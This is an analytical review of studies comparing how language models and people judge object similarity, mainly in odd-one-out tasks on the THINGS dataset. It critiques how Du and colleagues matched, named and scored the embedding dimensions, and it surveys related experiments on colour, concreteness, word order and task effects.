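A correlation between two similarity matrices can show that a model's judgements differ from people's, but not which properties explain the difference, so Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions one by one. Both models have dimensions for the main kinds of object, such as animals and food, and often divide these kinds more finely than people do. Neither has a dimension for red, white or black. It is harder to tell what these gaps mean for the models' concepts, because a dimension can be missing for several reasons.

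### Matching the dimensions

Each dimension is a column of 1,854 weights, one per object. Du and colleagues correlated each of a model's 66 columns with each of the 66 human columns across all the objects, which gave 4,356 correlations per model. A correlation is high if objects with large weights in one column also have large weights in the other. A typical column correlates strongly with only a few in the other system, and many have a single clear match.

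At a cut-off of 0.4, 31 of ChatGPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's have a human counterpart. To count the dimensions that all three systems share, the team lowered the cut-off to 0.2 and found 38 of 66. That result depends on the lower cut-off, because at most 31 of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions could have been shared by all three at 0.4.

Both cut-offs are lenient. The share of variance that two columns have in common is the square of their correlation, so it is 16% at 0.4 and 4% at 0.2. If two columns each applied to 100 of the 1,854 objects, with equal weights, they would have about five objects in common by chance. They would reach a correlation of 0.4 with 43 objects in common and 0.2 with 24, so two columns can count as the same dimension even if three quarters of their objects differ.

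The 0.2 cut-off is also hard to reconcile with how Du and colleagues treat columns from the same model, where they remove a column as a near-duplicate only if it correlates above 0.4 with another. They therefore treat two Gemini columns that correlate at 0.3 as different dimensions, but a Gemini column and a human column with the same correlation as a shared dimension.

The counts are somewhat inflated as well, because each model column is matched to whichever of the 66 human columns it correlates with most. Chance alone adds little to the correlations. If the 100 objects in each toy column were random, the best of 66 candidates would typically share about 11 objects with a given column, for a correlation of about 0.06. Related properties of real objects can add more. A model that doesn't represent whiteness could have a column for home appliances, and since many appliances are white, that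 column might well reach 0.2 with the human "white" column. With 66 candidates, some indirect match like this is likely. One could check for it by shuffling the weights among objects of the same category, since any match that remained would reflect only the category.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, fitted embeddings to human choices and to choices they derived from VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. To test whether dimensions reappeared across repeated fits, they picked the best match using half of the objects and measured the correlation on the other half, so that chance similarities in the first half wouldn't inflate the result. The same precaution would work for matching models with people, but it wouldn't solve the appliance problem, since appliances are white in both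 halves.

Several model columns can also match the same human dimension. If a model has separate columns for birds, insects and livestock, all three may correlate with the human "animal-related" column and add three matches to the count. So the 31 matched columns in ChatGPT-3.5 don't imply that 31 human dimensions have counterparts in the model. Mahner and colleagues addressed this by matching every human dimension twice, once allowing network dimensions to be reused and once not. Their best pairs correlated at 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually from there. If the models behave similarly, no obvious gap separates shared dimensions from unshared ones, and any total depends heavily on the chosen correlation cutoff.

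### Shared, split and merged dimensions

Du and colleagues list animals, food, electronics and transport among the dimensions common to people and both models. ChatGPT-3.5 divides these categories much more finely than people do, with separate dimensions for vegetables and fruit, for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for wild animals and livestock. The table below counts labels in the team's full list. It leaves out colours and shapes that appear only as part of a combined label, as in "wood-related/brown".

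| Labels that name | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food or drink | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Animals | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Vehicles or transport | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A single colour | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| A shape | 3 | 3 | 10 |

These counts are rough because they are based on the dimensions' names, but the differences are large. ChatGPT-3.5 has ten dimensions for food and drink, while people have three (food, drink and dessert). The definitions in its prompt may contribute to this, since they often include the narrow category an object belongs to.

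Du and colleagues describe the vegetable, frozen-treat, headwear and livestock dimensions as missing in humans. People can still tell a vegetable from a fruit. The human embedding has one broad food column, but it can separate a carrot from an apple through other columns, such as those for colour and shape. The headwear and livestock dimensions may not be missing, since the human embedding has columns labelled "head-related" and "farm-related/historical", which sound like plausible matches.

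Splitting a human dimension into smaller ones also makes the matching erratic. Suppose 180 of the objects are food, 40 of those are fruit and 12 are nuts, and every column contains only ones and zeros. A fruit column then correlates with the food column at 0.45 and counts as a match at either cut-off. A nut column correlates at only 0.25 and falls below the stricter cut-off, although every nut is food. Some of the 35 ChatGPT-3.5 dimensions without a strong human counterpart could therefore be small pieces of a human dimension rather than dimensions that people lack.

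How finely an embedding divides things depends partly on how it was fitted. When Hebart and colleagues enlarged the human dataset, a dessert dimension appeared where there had been only food. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* fitted embeddings to people's similarity judgements about wood. The five best fits to the same answers had between five and nine dimensions, yet the best fit's similarity matrix correlated with those of the other four at 0.92 on average. Much the same judgements can thus support a coarser or a finer set of dimensions, so ten food dimensions don't prove that ChatGPT-3.5 has a richer concept of food.

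Gemini splits and merges human dimensions too. The human dimension for fluids and drinks corresponds to two in Gemini, one for containers and one for fluids. Conversely, Gemini's "insect-related/disgusting" dimension corresponds to two human ones, "animal-related" and "disgusting/slimy". Du and colleagues call this an amalgamation, but Gemini also has a general animal dimension, so the overlap doesn't mean that it confuses animals with disgusting things.

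Narrow categories may also help explain why the model embeddings need fewer dimensions per object than the human one. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to ChatGPT-3.5's lack of visual input and to Gemini's weaker integration of vision and language. This fits the absence of colour dimensions, since a strawberry can't score on "red" if the embedding has no such dimension. But a fruit dimension is also more informative about a strawberry than a food dimension is, so a system with narrow categories could need fewer dimensions per object even if it took just as many properties into account. The model embeddings also capture less of what is predictable in the models' choices than the human embedding does for human choices, and capturing the rest might take more dimensions.

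### Colour, shape and arrangement

The seven human colour dimensions are white, red, black, sand-coloured, green, yellow and orange. ChatGPT-3.5 has no colour dimension. Gemini has one for colourful things and one labelled "plant-related/green", but none for a single colour by itself, even though it judged the photographs.

Du and colleagues write that ChatGPT-3.5 also lacks shape dimensions, but their own labels contradict this. The model's dimensions include "rodlike/elongated", "thin/flat-related" and "spiny/spiky/spiculate", as well as others for stringy and grainy things. It would be more accurate to say that ChatGPT-3.5 has fewer and coarser shape dimensions than people. The ones the team lists as unique to humans, such as tubular, spherical and elliptical, are fairly specific. People seem to make fine distinctions of shape, somewhat as ChatGPT-3.5 does with food.

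Gemini's visual dimensions mostly concern how things are arranged in the picture, such as "multiple/repetitive", "serried/stacked", "many things/aggregated" and "dense/many small things". "Multiple/repetitive" has the largest total weight of all Gemini's dimensions. The human embedding also has some dimensions of this kind, such as "oriented/many things", but its heaviest dimensions represent metallic or artificial things, food and animals.

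Arrangement is a property of the photograph more than of the object. If the picture for "nail" shows a heap of nails, Gemini may group it with a heap of beans, and a picture of one nail would have led to a different choice. People saw the same photographs, so the comparison is fair, but such a dimension reveals little about anyone's concept of a nail. THINGS has at least twelve photographs per object, so researchers could easily repeat some trials with other pictures to see which of Gemini's dimensions persist.

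Du and colleagues also had experts sort the dimensions into visual, semantic and mixed. Visual dimensions describe how an object looks, and semantic dimensions describe what it is or does. Both language models had more semantic dimensions than people, whose embedding drew more on visual properties. SimCLR, a network trained only on images, had 32 dimensions, the vast majority of them visual.

Mahner and colleagues found a similar contrast between people and image networks. Semantic dimensions dominated the human embedding, while VGG-16 and four other networks had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. The embedding of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, was still more visual than semantic, though less so than the others. So people rely on meaning more than image networks do, and on appearance more than ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini do.

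Sorting dimensions in this way takes judgement. In the study by Mahner and colleagues, the two raters were members of the laboratory but did not know whether each dimension came from people or a network. They agreed on 82% of the dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest. Du and colleagues say only that human experts examined the dimensions. Blinding would matter in their study because a rater who expects a text-only model to ignore appearance could easily classify "metallic/handle-related" as semantic.

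### Who named the dimensions

Much of the argument about which dimensions are shared relies on their names, most of which the researchers chose. For each model dimension, ten of the authors looked at the twelve objects with the highest weights and suggested labels of one or two words. The team made word clouds of these suggestions, and the lead authors then chose a name. For the human dimensions, they used the names from Hebart and colleagues. Different people therefore named the model and human dimensions, and similar wording is only weak evidence that two dimensions match, though the correlations do not depend on the names.

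Du and colleagues also judged whether a single label could clearly explain each dimension. They considered 60 of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions easy to interpret, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of the human ones. These differences are too small to conclude much from, especially since the raters were judging their own labels.

As a check, the team showed a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, nine pictures per dimension and asked it to describe their common theme. The team judged the answers inconsistent with the researchers' names for 12 of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 24 of Gemini Pro Vision's. Du and colleagues conclude that the newer model has trouble generalising across varied pictures.

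That may be right, but the disagreements affect the team's argument that Gemini Pro Vision resembles people in its sense of shape and space. The team cites four dimensions to support this argument, and all four are among the 24.

| Researchers' name | Gemini 1.5 Pro's name |
|---|---|
| Serried/stacked | Round objects/circular shapes |
| Grainy | Natural materials/raw materials |
| Dense/many small things | Natural textures/organic materials |
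| Round/curvature-related | Obsolete technology |

The researchers could still be right about all of these. But if a hypothetical column mixes old cameras, clocks and record players, someone looking for a visual theme may choose roundness, while someone looking for a category may choose old technology. Asking people outside the team to name the dimensions, without telling them where each one came from, would be a better test than asking another model.

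A name based on a column's top twelve objects may also not describe the rest of the column. Mahner and colleagues examined a pair of matching animal dimensions, one from people and one from VGG-16. The most typical pictures for both were animals, but the network's dimension also gave very low weights to some pictures of animals and high weights to cages, mesh and natural objects that weren't animals. A "string-related" pair differed in the same way. The labellers in that study saw thirty pictures per dimension, including some from well below the top, which makes a mixture easier to notice. The top twelve objects alone don't show whether Gemini's "animal-related" column also gives high weights to objects such as cages.

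### Which dimension decides a choice

Matching columns shows what the embeddings contain. To find out which dimension matters for a particular choice, Du and colleagues compute a relevance score. They delete one dimension at a time, recompute the probability of the choice with the other 65, and record the difference from the probability given by the full embedding.

In the toy example from the first section, the strawberry and the banana share the food dimension, the strawberry and the fire engine share the red dimension, and only the fire engine has a weight on the vehicle dimension. The table shows how each deletion changes the probability that someone picks the fire engine as the odd one out.

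| Deleted dimension | Probability of strawberry and banana | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Red | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Vehicle | 0.72 | 0 |

Deleting the food column reduces the similarity between the strawberry and the banana from 2.4 to 0, and the banana becomes the most likely odd one out. Deleting the red column removes the only property the fire engine shares with the strawberry, so the original choice becomes more likely, which is why red has a negative score. Deleting the vehicle column has no effect, because a property that only one of the three objects has adds nothing to any similarity.

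The scores depend on the triplet. If the grey pebble replaces the banana, red becomes the decisive dimension, with a relevance of 0.29 for pairing the strawberry with the fire engine.

Du and colleagues use the score to explain why models and people sometimes choose differently. In one case, the most relevant dimension was "red" for the human choice and "protective" for ChatGPT-3.5's, so the person chose by colour and the model by what the objects are for. When the team deleted "protective" from ChatGPT-3.5's embedding, the predicted choice stayed the same, and the most relevant dimension became "modern life-related", which is also semantic. The embedding had no "red" dimension that could have replaced it. In a triplet for Gemini, deleting "plant-related/green" changed the predicted odd one out from a downspout to limes.

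These deletions change the fitted embedding but leave the language model unchanged. The score therefore explains the embedding's predictions, and explains the model's behaviour only as far as the two agree. ChatGPT-3.5's embedding predicts 56.7% of the model's held-out choices, so for many triplets the score would explain a choice the model didn't make.

Scores from two embeddings are also hard to compare if one has finer categories. Suppose a model had separate columns for food and fruit, each contributing 1.2 to the similarity of strawberry and banana. The total would still be 2.4 and the probability still 0.72, but deleting either column would lower the probability only to 0.43, so each column's relevance would be 0.28 instead of 0.53. ChatGPT-3.5 has ten food dimensions, so food could affect its judgements as much as it affects people's without any single food dimension scoring high.

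Measuring how often people and models choose for different reasons requires many triplets. Mahner and colleagues applied the same kind of score to 10 million and recorded the most relevant dimension each time. Semantic dimensions were even more dominant in people's choices than in the human embedding as a whole, while VGG-16's choices depended more on visual and mixed ones. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the network made the same choice even though their representations differed strongly. A language model could likewise agree with people on the fire engine for largely unrelated reasons, which counting matching answers would not reveal. Applying the score to all 4.7 million trials that people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini share would show how often this happens with language models.

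### Why a dimension might be missing

Not knowing which things are red probably doesn't fully explain why ChatGPT-3.5 lacks a "red" dimension, because its answer to one triplet changed to match the human one when it was told to focus on redness or colour. One triplet is weak evidence, since a random guess would match a third of the time. Still, language models may well lack knowledge of sensory properties in general. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models match human ratings poorly on features tied to the senses and to movement.

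It is risky to infer a lack of knowledge from a missing dimension. The human embedding has no dimension for vegetables, though people know what vegetables are. Zheng and colleagues point out that participants know much more about each object than the task requires, and that the embedding captures only what is needed to explain their choices. According to *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact* (2020), the hypothesis behind the method is that people comparing two objects think of situations in which they might find or use them, and the dimensions reflect whatever comes to mind. On this view, a model without a "red" dimension may have learned that strawberries are red but not use that information when asked for the odd one out without further instructions.

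Another possibility is that the model's input lacked the information. ChatGPT-3.5 read definitions, which often leave out colour. When Du and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 detailed descriptions of the photographs instead, its embedding gained a colour dimension, one for texture and at least three for spatial properties.

These new dimensions are more informative than the small rise in the correlation with the human similarity matrix, because they show that a text-only model can organise objects by colour if the text mentions it. However, the team derived the choices from Llama's internal activity instead of asking it to choose, so the test shows that colour was available inside the model but not whether Llama would have used it in an answer. Shared wording could also produce the same result. If two descriptions both contain the word "red", the model's internal activity will reflect that word,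 so they will look more alike whether or not the model connects redness with the object.

Gemini received the photographs, so missing input can't explain why it lacks a "red" or "black" dimension. It may have recognised the colours but given them little weight compared with what the objects were. Its dimensions for colourful things and for green plants suggest that colour had some influence on its judgements.

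The fitting procedure could also have hidden a colour dimension. If Du and colleagues kept the 66 dimensions with the largest total weights, as they report in the revised version of their paper, weaker ones were dropped. In the human embedding, which is sorted in the same way, "orange" comes only 59th. A colour dimension of similar strength in a model with ten food dimensions might have ranked just below 66th. The rule against near-duplicates could have had a similar effect. If Gemini had separate dimensions for plants and green things that correlated above 0.4, only one would have been kept. Hebart and colleagues found, with more data, that the first human embedding had merged plants and green in a similar way.

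This explanation works better for green than for red. Most green objects in a set like THINGS are presumably plants or vegetables, so a column for either category could easily absorb green. Red objects are spread over fruit, vehicles, clothing and much else, so no category column could easily absorb red. ChatGPT-3.5 also lacks all seven human colour dimensions, and the fitting is unlikely to have removed every one of them.

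There is good evidence that the human dimensions don't depend on one algorithm. VICE, the alternative to SPoSE, finds 45 dimensions in human choices, which *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes as similar to the SPoSE dimensions in number and appearance. Fitting VICE to the publicly available answers of ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini would be the corresponding check for the models.

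The evidence suggests that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks colour dimensions mainly because its prompts said little about colour and the task didn't lead it to supply that information. For Gemini, the most likely reason is that it gives colour less weight than people do, though green also seems to be partly merged with other dimensions. Both conclusions are tentative, but the released data would allow two fairly direct tests.

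One test is to predict the human "red" column from all 66 of a model's columns at once, instead of matching it to a single column. If a weighted combination predicted redness well for objects not used to fit it, information about colour would be present but spread over several dimensions. As with the "white" column and home appliances, researchers would need to check that the combination could tell red objects from others of the same kind.

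The other test, which needs no model embedding, would be to select the triplets in which "red" has the highest relevance for people and count how often each model made the human choice. *Human alignment of neural network representations* does a similar analysis of image models, reporting accuracy separately for individual human dimensions, and finds that the ranking of the models changes somewhat from one dimension to another. If Gemini matched the human choice on no more than a third of the red triplets, the rate expected by chance, it would be ignoring colour. If it did much better, it would be using colour in a way that the fitted embedding had missed, although some of those triplets may have a second reason for the same answer. Experimenters can avoid that problem by choosing three items for which colour favours one answer and shape or category favours another.

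## Small controlled experiments with words and pictures

In the full-scale experiment, differences between people and ChatGPT-3.5 could come from the model or from its written input. Smaller experiments can separate such causes because researchers can select items deliberately and change one thing at a time, such as the task, the order of the words, or whether people see pictures or read names.

### Changing the task

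If people have a stable sense of how similar a hammer and a saw are, different ways of asking should give similar answers. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this on people and models, using 30 concepts, half tools and half reptiles or amphibians.

They used three tasks. For feature listing, the human data came from an existing Belgian study in which 1,003 people wrote down, in Dutch, ten features for each of several words, and four raters judged which features applied to which things. Things that share more features count as more similar. In an anchored triplet task, 18 American crowd workers each made 200 choices about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. In the last task, ten crowd workers rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from one to seven. The human datasets differ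 in language, country and period as well as in task, which makes any agreement between them more impressive.

The researchers turned each dataset into a three-dimensional map of the 30 concepts, with similar concepts close together. They used ordinal embedding for the triplets.

To compare two maps, one shifts, rotates, flips and rescales the first until its points lie as close as possible to the same points in the second. The squared Procrustes correlation then measures how much of the spread the two maps have in common:

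squared Procrustes correlation = 1 − (sum of remaining squared distances / total squared spread)

The value is 1 if the maps have the same shape, whatever their size or orientation. The table gives the values as percentages for the human maps compared with each other and with those of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model before ChatGPT.

| | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
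| Human features | | 96% | 84% |
| Human triplets | 96% | | 72% |
| Human ratings | 84% | 72% | |
| GPT-3 features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| GPT-3 triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| GPT-3 ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that human concepts keep their structure across tasks, unlike those of language models. For GPT-3, nearly all the evidence for this comes from its ratings, which match the human maps poorly and account for less than half of the variation in GPT-3's own maps from features and triplets. But the feature and triplet maps agree with each other at 72%, the same as the lowest human value, and GPT-3's features match people's ratings better than people's own features do.

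In their conclusion, Suresh and colleagues are harsher on the model than their results justify. They write that its triplet map did not align well with human features, although they report a figure of 82%. For people, they quote only 96%, the highest of the three values.

GPT-3's ratings could also be poor for reasons unrelated to concepts. The human ratings combine the answers of ten people, whereas GPT-3 apparently gave a single whole number for each pair. With only seven possible values for 435 pairs, many pairs must have tied. A model that is bad at using a seven-point scale would look incoherent even if its underlying similarity judgements were stable.

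Two of Google's models, FLAN-T5 XXL and FLAN-UL2, also did the triplets and ratings, but sometimes failed at the task. FLAN-T5 XXL judged a shovel more similar to an alligator than to a spanner. When the options were a caiman and a crocodile, FLAN-UL2 answered "dangerous".

GPT-3's own feature lists contained oddities such as anvils that "have wings", so the researchers asked it a yes-or-no question about every combination of the 30 concepts and 580 features. It answered yes to 7,845 of the 17,400 questions, or 45%. That is roughly the share one would expect if it answered yes to most animal features for every animal and most tool features for every tool.

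This points to a weakness in the choice of concepts, since a single obvious distinction can produce high agreement. If the divide between tools and reptiles accounts for 90% of the spread in each of two maps, their squared Procrustes correlation will be at least 0.81 (0.9 squared), even if the maps arrange the items within each group in unrelated ways.

The triplet accuracies raise the same doubt. The human map predicted 75% of held-out human choices, and GPT-3's map predicted 78% of GPT-3's. In 52% of all possible triplets, exactly one of the two options belongs to the same group as the reference word. If people always choose the option in the same group, a predictor based only on which things are tools and which are reptiles gets all of these right. On the others, such as whether an anvil is more similar to a caiman or a tortoise, it has to guess and gets half right, which brings its total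 to 76%. The accuracies therefore give no sign that either map captures which tools resemble each other. But the easy distinction makes the 14% for GPT-3's ratings look worse, because a map that merely kept tools well apart from reptiles should have scored far higher.

GPT-3 and the FLAN models are now several generations old, so the result provides little evidence about current models. It still shows the risk of relying on one task, since using only ratings would have led to a very different conclusion about GPT-3 than using only features.

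Suresh and colleagues propose a more general explanation. They suggest that people have a conceptual core that changes little from task to task. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, instead computes the meaning of each word from the surrounding text, including the instructions, and so may have no such core. This explanation would apply to newer transformers too, so if one gave coherent answers across all three tasks, that would show that dependence on context does not prevent coherence. When the researchers had some of the models reason step by step before answering, the models' maps moved closer to the human ones, but only some became more coherent, and none reached the human level. The same group has since compared 77 models.

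### Concrete and abstract words

In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single property, concreteness, contributes to agreement between humans and models. They took 40 German nouns from one cluster of related words, such as those for body, face and figure, to avoid an easy split between two kinds of thing. The nouns ranged from concrete to abstract, and the researchers matched the concrete and abstract ones for length, spelling and frequency.

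Forty native speakers judged all 9,880 possible triplets of these words, with one person per triplet. Each pair appeared with 38 different third words, and its similarity is the share of those 38 trials in which the third word was the odd one out. Participants then rated how concrete each word was. Words with similar concreteness ratings tended to be judged similar in the odd-one-out task, even though nobody had mentioned concreteness during it. The correlation was 0.53 after the researchers accounted for word length, spelling and frequency.

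Iaia and colleagues compared the human similarities with distances between word vectors, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words, rather than having the models do the task. Two sets of vectors came from fastText and word2vec, older methods that learn one fixed vector per word. The others were the starting vectors of the language models BERT and GPT-2, before the models process any context. The results therefore show what these vectors contain, and a full model might answer quite differently.

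| Source of the vectors | Correlation with human similarities |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 |
| fastText | 0.51 |
| BERT large | 0.37 |
| BERT base | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 |

The older methods did best. BERT and GPT-2 often split a word into pieces, and the researchers averaged the vectors of the pieces, which may have made these models somewhat less accurate.

To remove concreteness from the vectors, the researchers used several hundred other words to learn how a word's vector changes with its concreteness. They then predicted the vector of each of the 40 nouns from its concreteness alone and subtracted the prediction. The correlations with people fell by 20.6% on average. The word2vec correlation fell by 26%, from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing length, spelling or frequency never lowered a correlation by more than 7.6%, and removing emotional tone or how easy the thing is to picture also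 had less effect than removing concreteness.

From this, Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and language models converge on concreteness "but not on other dimensions". The second half of that claim goes too far, because about four fifths of the agreement remained after they removed concreteness, so something else must support it. Nobody would expect most of the other properties they tested, such as word length, to determine similarity of meaning. They also chose the words to vary in concreteness, which gives that property more influence than it would have in a random set of nouns. The concreteness scores they subtracted came from a program that also uses word vectors, which could have enlarged the effect a little.

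Concreteness matters to people, but it could not appear among the 66 human dimensions because THINGS contains no abstract concepts, such as justice.

### Changing the order of the objects

In both of these studies, people and models judged triplets of words. *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments* (McKnight and Fyshe, 2024) used human judgements of photographs. McKnight and Fyshe gave GPT-3.5 the 1.46 million triplets of the first THINGS dataset as plain names, without the definitions that Du and colleagues supplied. Collecting the answers took a week and cost $722.

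GPT-3.5's answers depended strongly on an object's position in the list, while people chose each of the three positions about equally often. McKnight and Fyshe say they cancelled out this effect by asking about every triplet in all six possible orders and taking the most common answer. But they report 4,385,040 responses, which is only three per triplet, and they do not explain the difference. Three well-chosen orders would be enough to put every object in every position once.

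Du and colleagues used the same family of models, so this preference for certain positions makes it more likely that object order contributed to ChatGPT-3.5's low noise ceiling.

McKnight and Fyshe used the same kind of model as SPoSE to fit a sparse embedding to the majority answers. Six members of their team labelled its 39 largest dimensions, and more than half of these dimensions correlated above 0.5 with a human dimension that had a similar label.

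The researchers also looked for human dimensions that GPT-3.5 captured badly. Even a new embedding of human answers does not reproduce every human dimension perfectly, so they refitted both the human and the GPT-3.5 data eight times and recorded how much worse the GPT-3.5 embeddings did on each dimension. With this control, a dimension counts less against GPT-3.5 if new human embeddings also reproduce it poorly.

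The dimensions with the largest gaps included "red", "colorful" and one for brownish, wooden things. Du and colleagues found much the same gap in ChatGPT-3.5, so their definitions cannot have caused it simply by drawing attention away from colour. But names also leave out colour, and McKnight and Fyshe attribute part of the gap to people having seen pictures.

In their other manipulation, they mixed human and GPT-3.5 answers. They kept a portion of the human data, used GPT-3.5's answers for the rest of the 1.46 million triplets, and fitted an embedding to the mixture. They then correlated the embedding's similarity matrix with matrices from a separate set of human judgements. For comparison, they did the same with the human portion alone.

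| Portion of human answers kept | Human answers alone | GPT-3.5 answers added |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.93 | |
| 75% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 12.5% | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| None | | 0.44 |

Adding GPT-3.5's answers made the embedding less human-like at every proportion tested. About 180,000 human answers gave a correlation of 0.85, and adding 1.3 million answers from the model reduced it to 0.51. The difference between GPT-3.5 and people must be largely systematic, because if it came only from random slips, so many extra answers should have helped, or at least done little harm.

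The size of the gap depends somewhat on the similarity measure. McKnight and Fyshe used inner products, as SPoSE does. With cosines, which ignore the overall size of an object's weights, the score for the full human data falls to 0.81, while GPT-3.5's score stays at 0.44. The gap is still wide, but neither measure separates the effect of the model from the effect of reading names instead of seeing photographs.

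### Setting colour against shape

In most random triplets, the odd one out is easy to pick by category, and colour hardly matters. For *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) built sets in which only colour and shape could determine the answer. They photographed toy blocks in ten shapes and four colours and tested the multimodal models Gemini 1.5 (Google), GPT-4o (OpenAI) and Claude (Anthropic).

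A set of three might contain a green cube, a yellow cube and a green cylinder. If the model picks the yellow cube as the odd one out, two green objects remain, so it has grouped by colour. If it picks the cylinder, two cubes remain, so it has grouped by shape. Larger sets add more green cubes, up to a total of six objects. The models received each set either as photographs or as short descriptions such as "a red cube".

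In this task and two related ones, which involved extending a made-up name to new blocks, the models chose by shape more often than by colour. The preference was only moderate, so they still chose by colour fairly often. In the odd-one-out task, Gemini almost always picked one of the two objects with a unique feature, which suggests that it was following the task rather than choosing at random.

Photographs strengthened the preference for shape in both naming tasks, but in the odd-one-out task they did so only for Gemini. Claude's preference for shape was stronger with descriptions, and GPT-4o showed the same tendency, but too weakly to rule out chance. When there were exactly three objects, Gemini favoured shape more strongly in both formats, and its preference was stronger with descriptions than with photographs. Allen and colleagues examined the answers but found no reason for this change.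 It makes a general conclusion harder to draw, because the trials with THINGS all have three objects.

The models also relied more on colour when a description mentioned it first, as in "an object that has color red and shape cube", than when the shape came first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may be picking up a convention of human conversation. People tend to mention what is relevant, so a model might treat the first property as the important one. If ChatGPT-3.5 has the same tendency, the definitions in the full-scale experiment could have strengthened its category dimensions, because a definition usually names the category early.

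Gemini Pro Vision lacks a dimension for red, but these results make it less likely that this is because multimodal models can't compare things by colour. The evidence is indirect because the results come from Gemini 1.5, a later model. Colour did influence its choices among toy blocks, which have no use, habitat or typical owner. The objects in THINGS differ in all these ways, so a model that gives colour a little weight could still show no colour dimension there.

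The experiment with blocks is less informative about text-only models, because a description such as "a red cube" gives the model the colour. Repeating it with the names of objects that have a typical colour, such as "strawberry", would test whether the model can supply the colour itself and use it. Allen and colleagues also did not test people. The human preference for shape that they cite comes mainly from studies of how children learn words, so it is unclear how often adults would choose the yellow cube.

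### Giving people words instead of pictures

GPT-3.5's colour gap should be compared with results from people who read the same names. *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* (Turini and Võ, 2022) is the closest match in method. One group of 43 people did the odd-one-out task with pictures of 45 household objects, and another group of 43 did it with the objects' German names. Each group covered all 14,190 possible triplets.

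Turini and Võ tested whether people group objects by where they belong in a home. Both groups of participants tended to pair objects from the same room, and within a room they favoured objects from the same spot, such as a sink and a toothbrush. They also tended to pair large fixtures with each other and small movable things with each other.

People who read names and people who saw pictures differed mainly in degree. Belonging to the same room raised the log odds that people would pair two objects by about 1.08, and the effect was 0.28 weaker for names than for pictures. Visual resemblance, measured by the later layers of an image-recognition network, also had less influence on people who read names, while word length had more. So names shift people's judgements away from appearance, and text-only models differ from people who saw photographs in the same direction. The study can't show whether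 this extends to colour, because Turini and Võ made all the pictures grey to rule out its influence.

In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to arrange 100 colour photographs of whole scenes on a screen, with similar ones close together, and to do the same with 100 one-sentence captions. The photograph and caption sessions were at least a week apart. This task differs from the odd-one-out task, but it also produces a similarity matrix.

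The matrices for photographs and captions, averaged over all participants, correlated at 0.78. The correlation also appeared in the first session, when each person had seen only one kind of material, so memory of the photographs cannot fully explain it. One person's arrangement of the photographs correlated with another person's arrangement of the captions at only 0.16 on average. Averaging over 63 people removes most individual differences, so the higher figure describes what the group has in common. People also agreed with each other less about captions than about photographs, presumably because a caption leaves more details for the reader to imagine.

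The 0.78 may be somewhat high for this purpose. The selection procedure spread the 100 scenes as widely as possible according to their captions, so the scenes differ in ways that captions express well. A caption also contains more information than a single noun.

Even so, these two studies suggest that words preserve much of the overall structure of people's similarity judgements. The change from pictures to names is therefore unlikely to be the only reason GPT-3.5's correlation with people was as low as 0.44, though the items and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The change might still explain the missing colour dimensions, because people who read names could largely neglect colour without lowering the overall correlation much.

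The human judgements on the THINGS nouns are the best available data for settling this. If an embedding of those judgements also had weak colour dimensions, the gap in text-only models would mostly come from using names instead of pictures. A clear dimension for red in the human data would make the models the more likely cause. The comparison would be more informative if researchers gave the models the nouns alone, in varying order, as McKnight and Fyshe did.

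Other human data on words are less suited to the question. *The Three Terms Task* (Borghesani, Armoza and colleagues, 2023) provides an open set of human judgements about words for comparison with language models. In *Taste Metaphors Ground Emotion Concepts Through the Shared Attribute of Valence*, people did the odd-one-out task with words for colours, tastes and emotions, such as "green", "unripe" and "envy". Their choices can show how people relate green to envy, but not whether the word "lime" brings green to mind.

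Research with blind people comes closer, since they must learn about colour largely from what others tell them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort the same kinds of food into groups. An embedding of their choices would probably have no colour dimension either, even though most of them knew the colours.

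## Comparisons across many models

ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision differ in too many ways for researchers to tell, by comparing them, what makes a model more human-like. With dozens of models, researchers can look for properties that the more human-like ones share. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, using 77 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models have from about 100 million to 42 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

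The 18 models that agreed best with people had all gone through instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Model size had a less consistent effect, and training on images did not seem to help. It is less clear whether instruction tuning changes a model's concepts or just makes it better at the task.

### From 35,000 answers to one score

The researchers chose 128 THINGS objects, such as lion, banjo and taxi, that vary in size, in familiarity, and in whether they are alive or artificial. Each model answered 35,000 randomly drawn anchored questions, such as whether a hyena or a banjo is more similar to a lion, and had to reply with only the name of the object it chose. These questions make up about 3% of the roughly one million possible.

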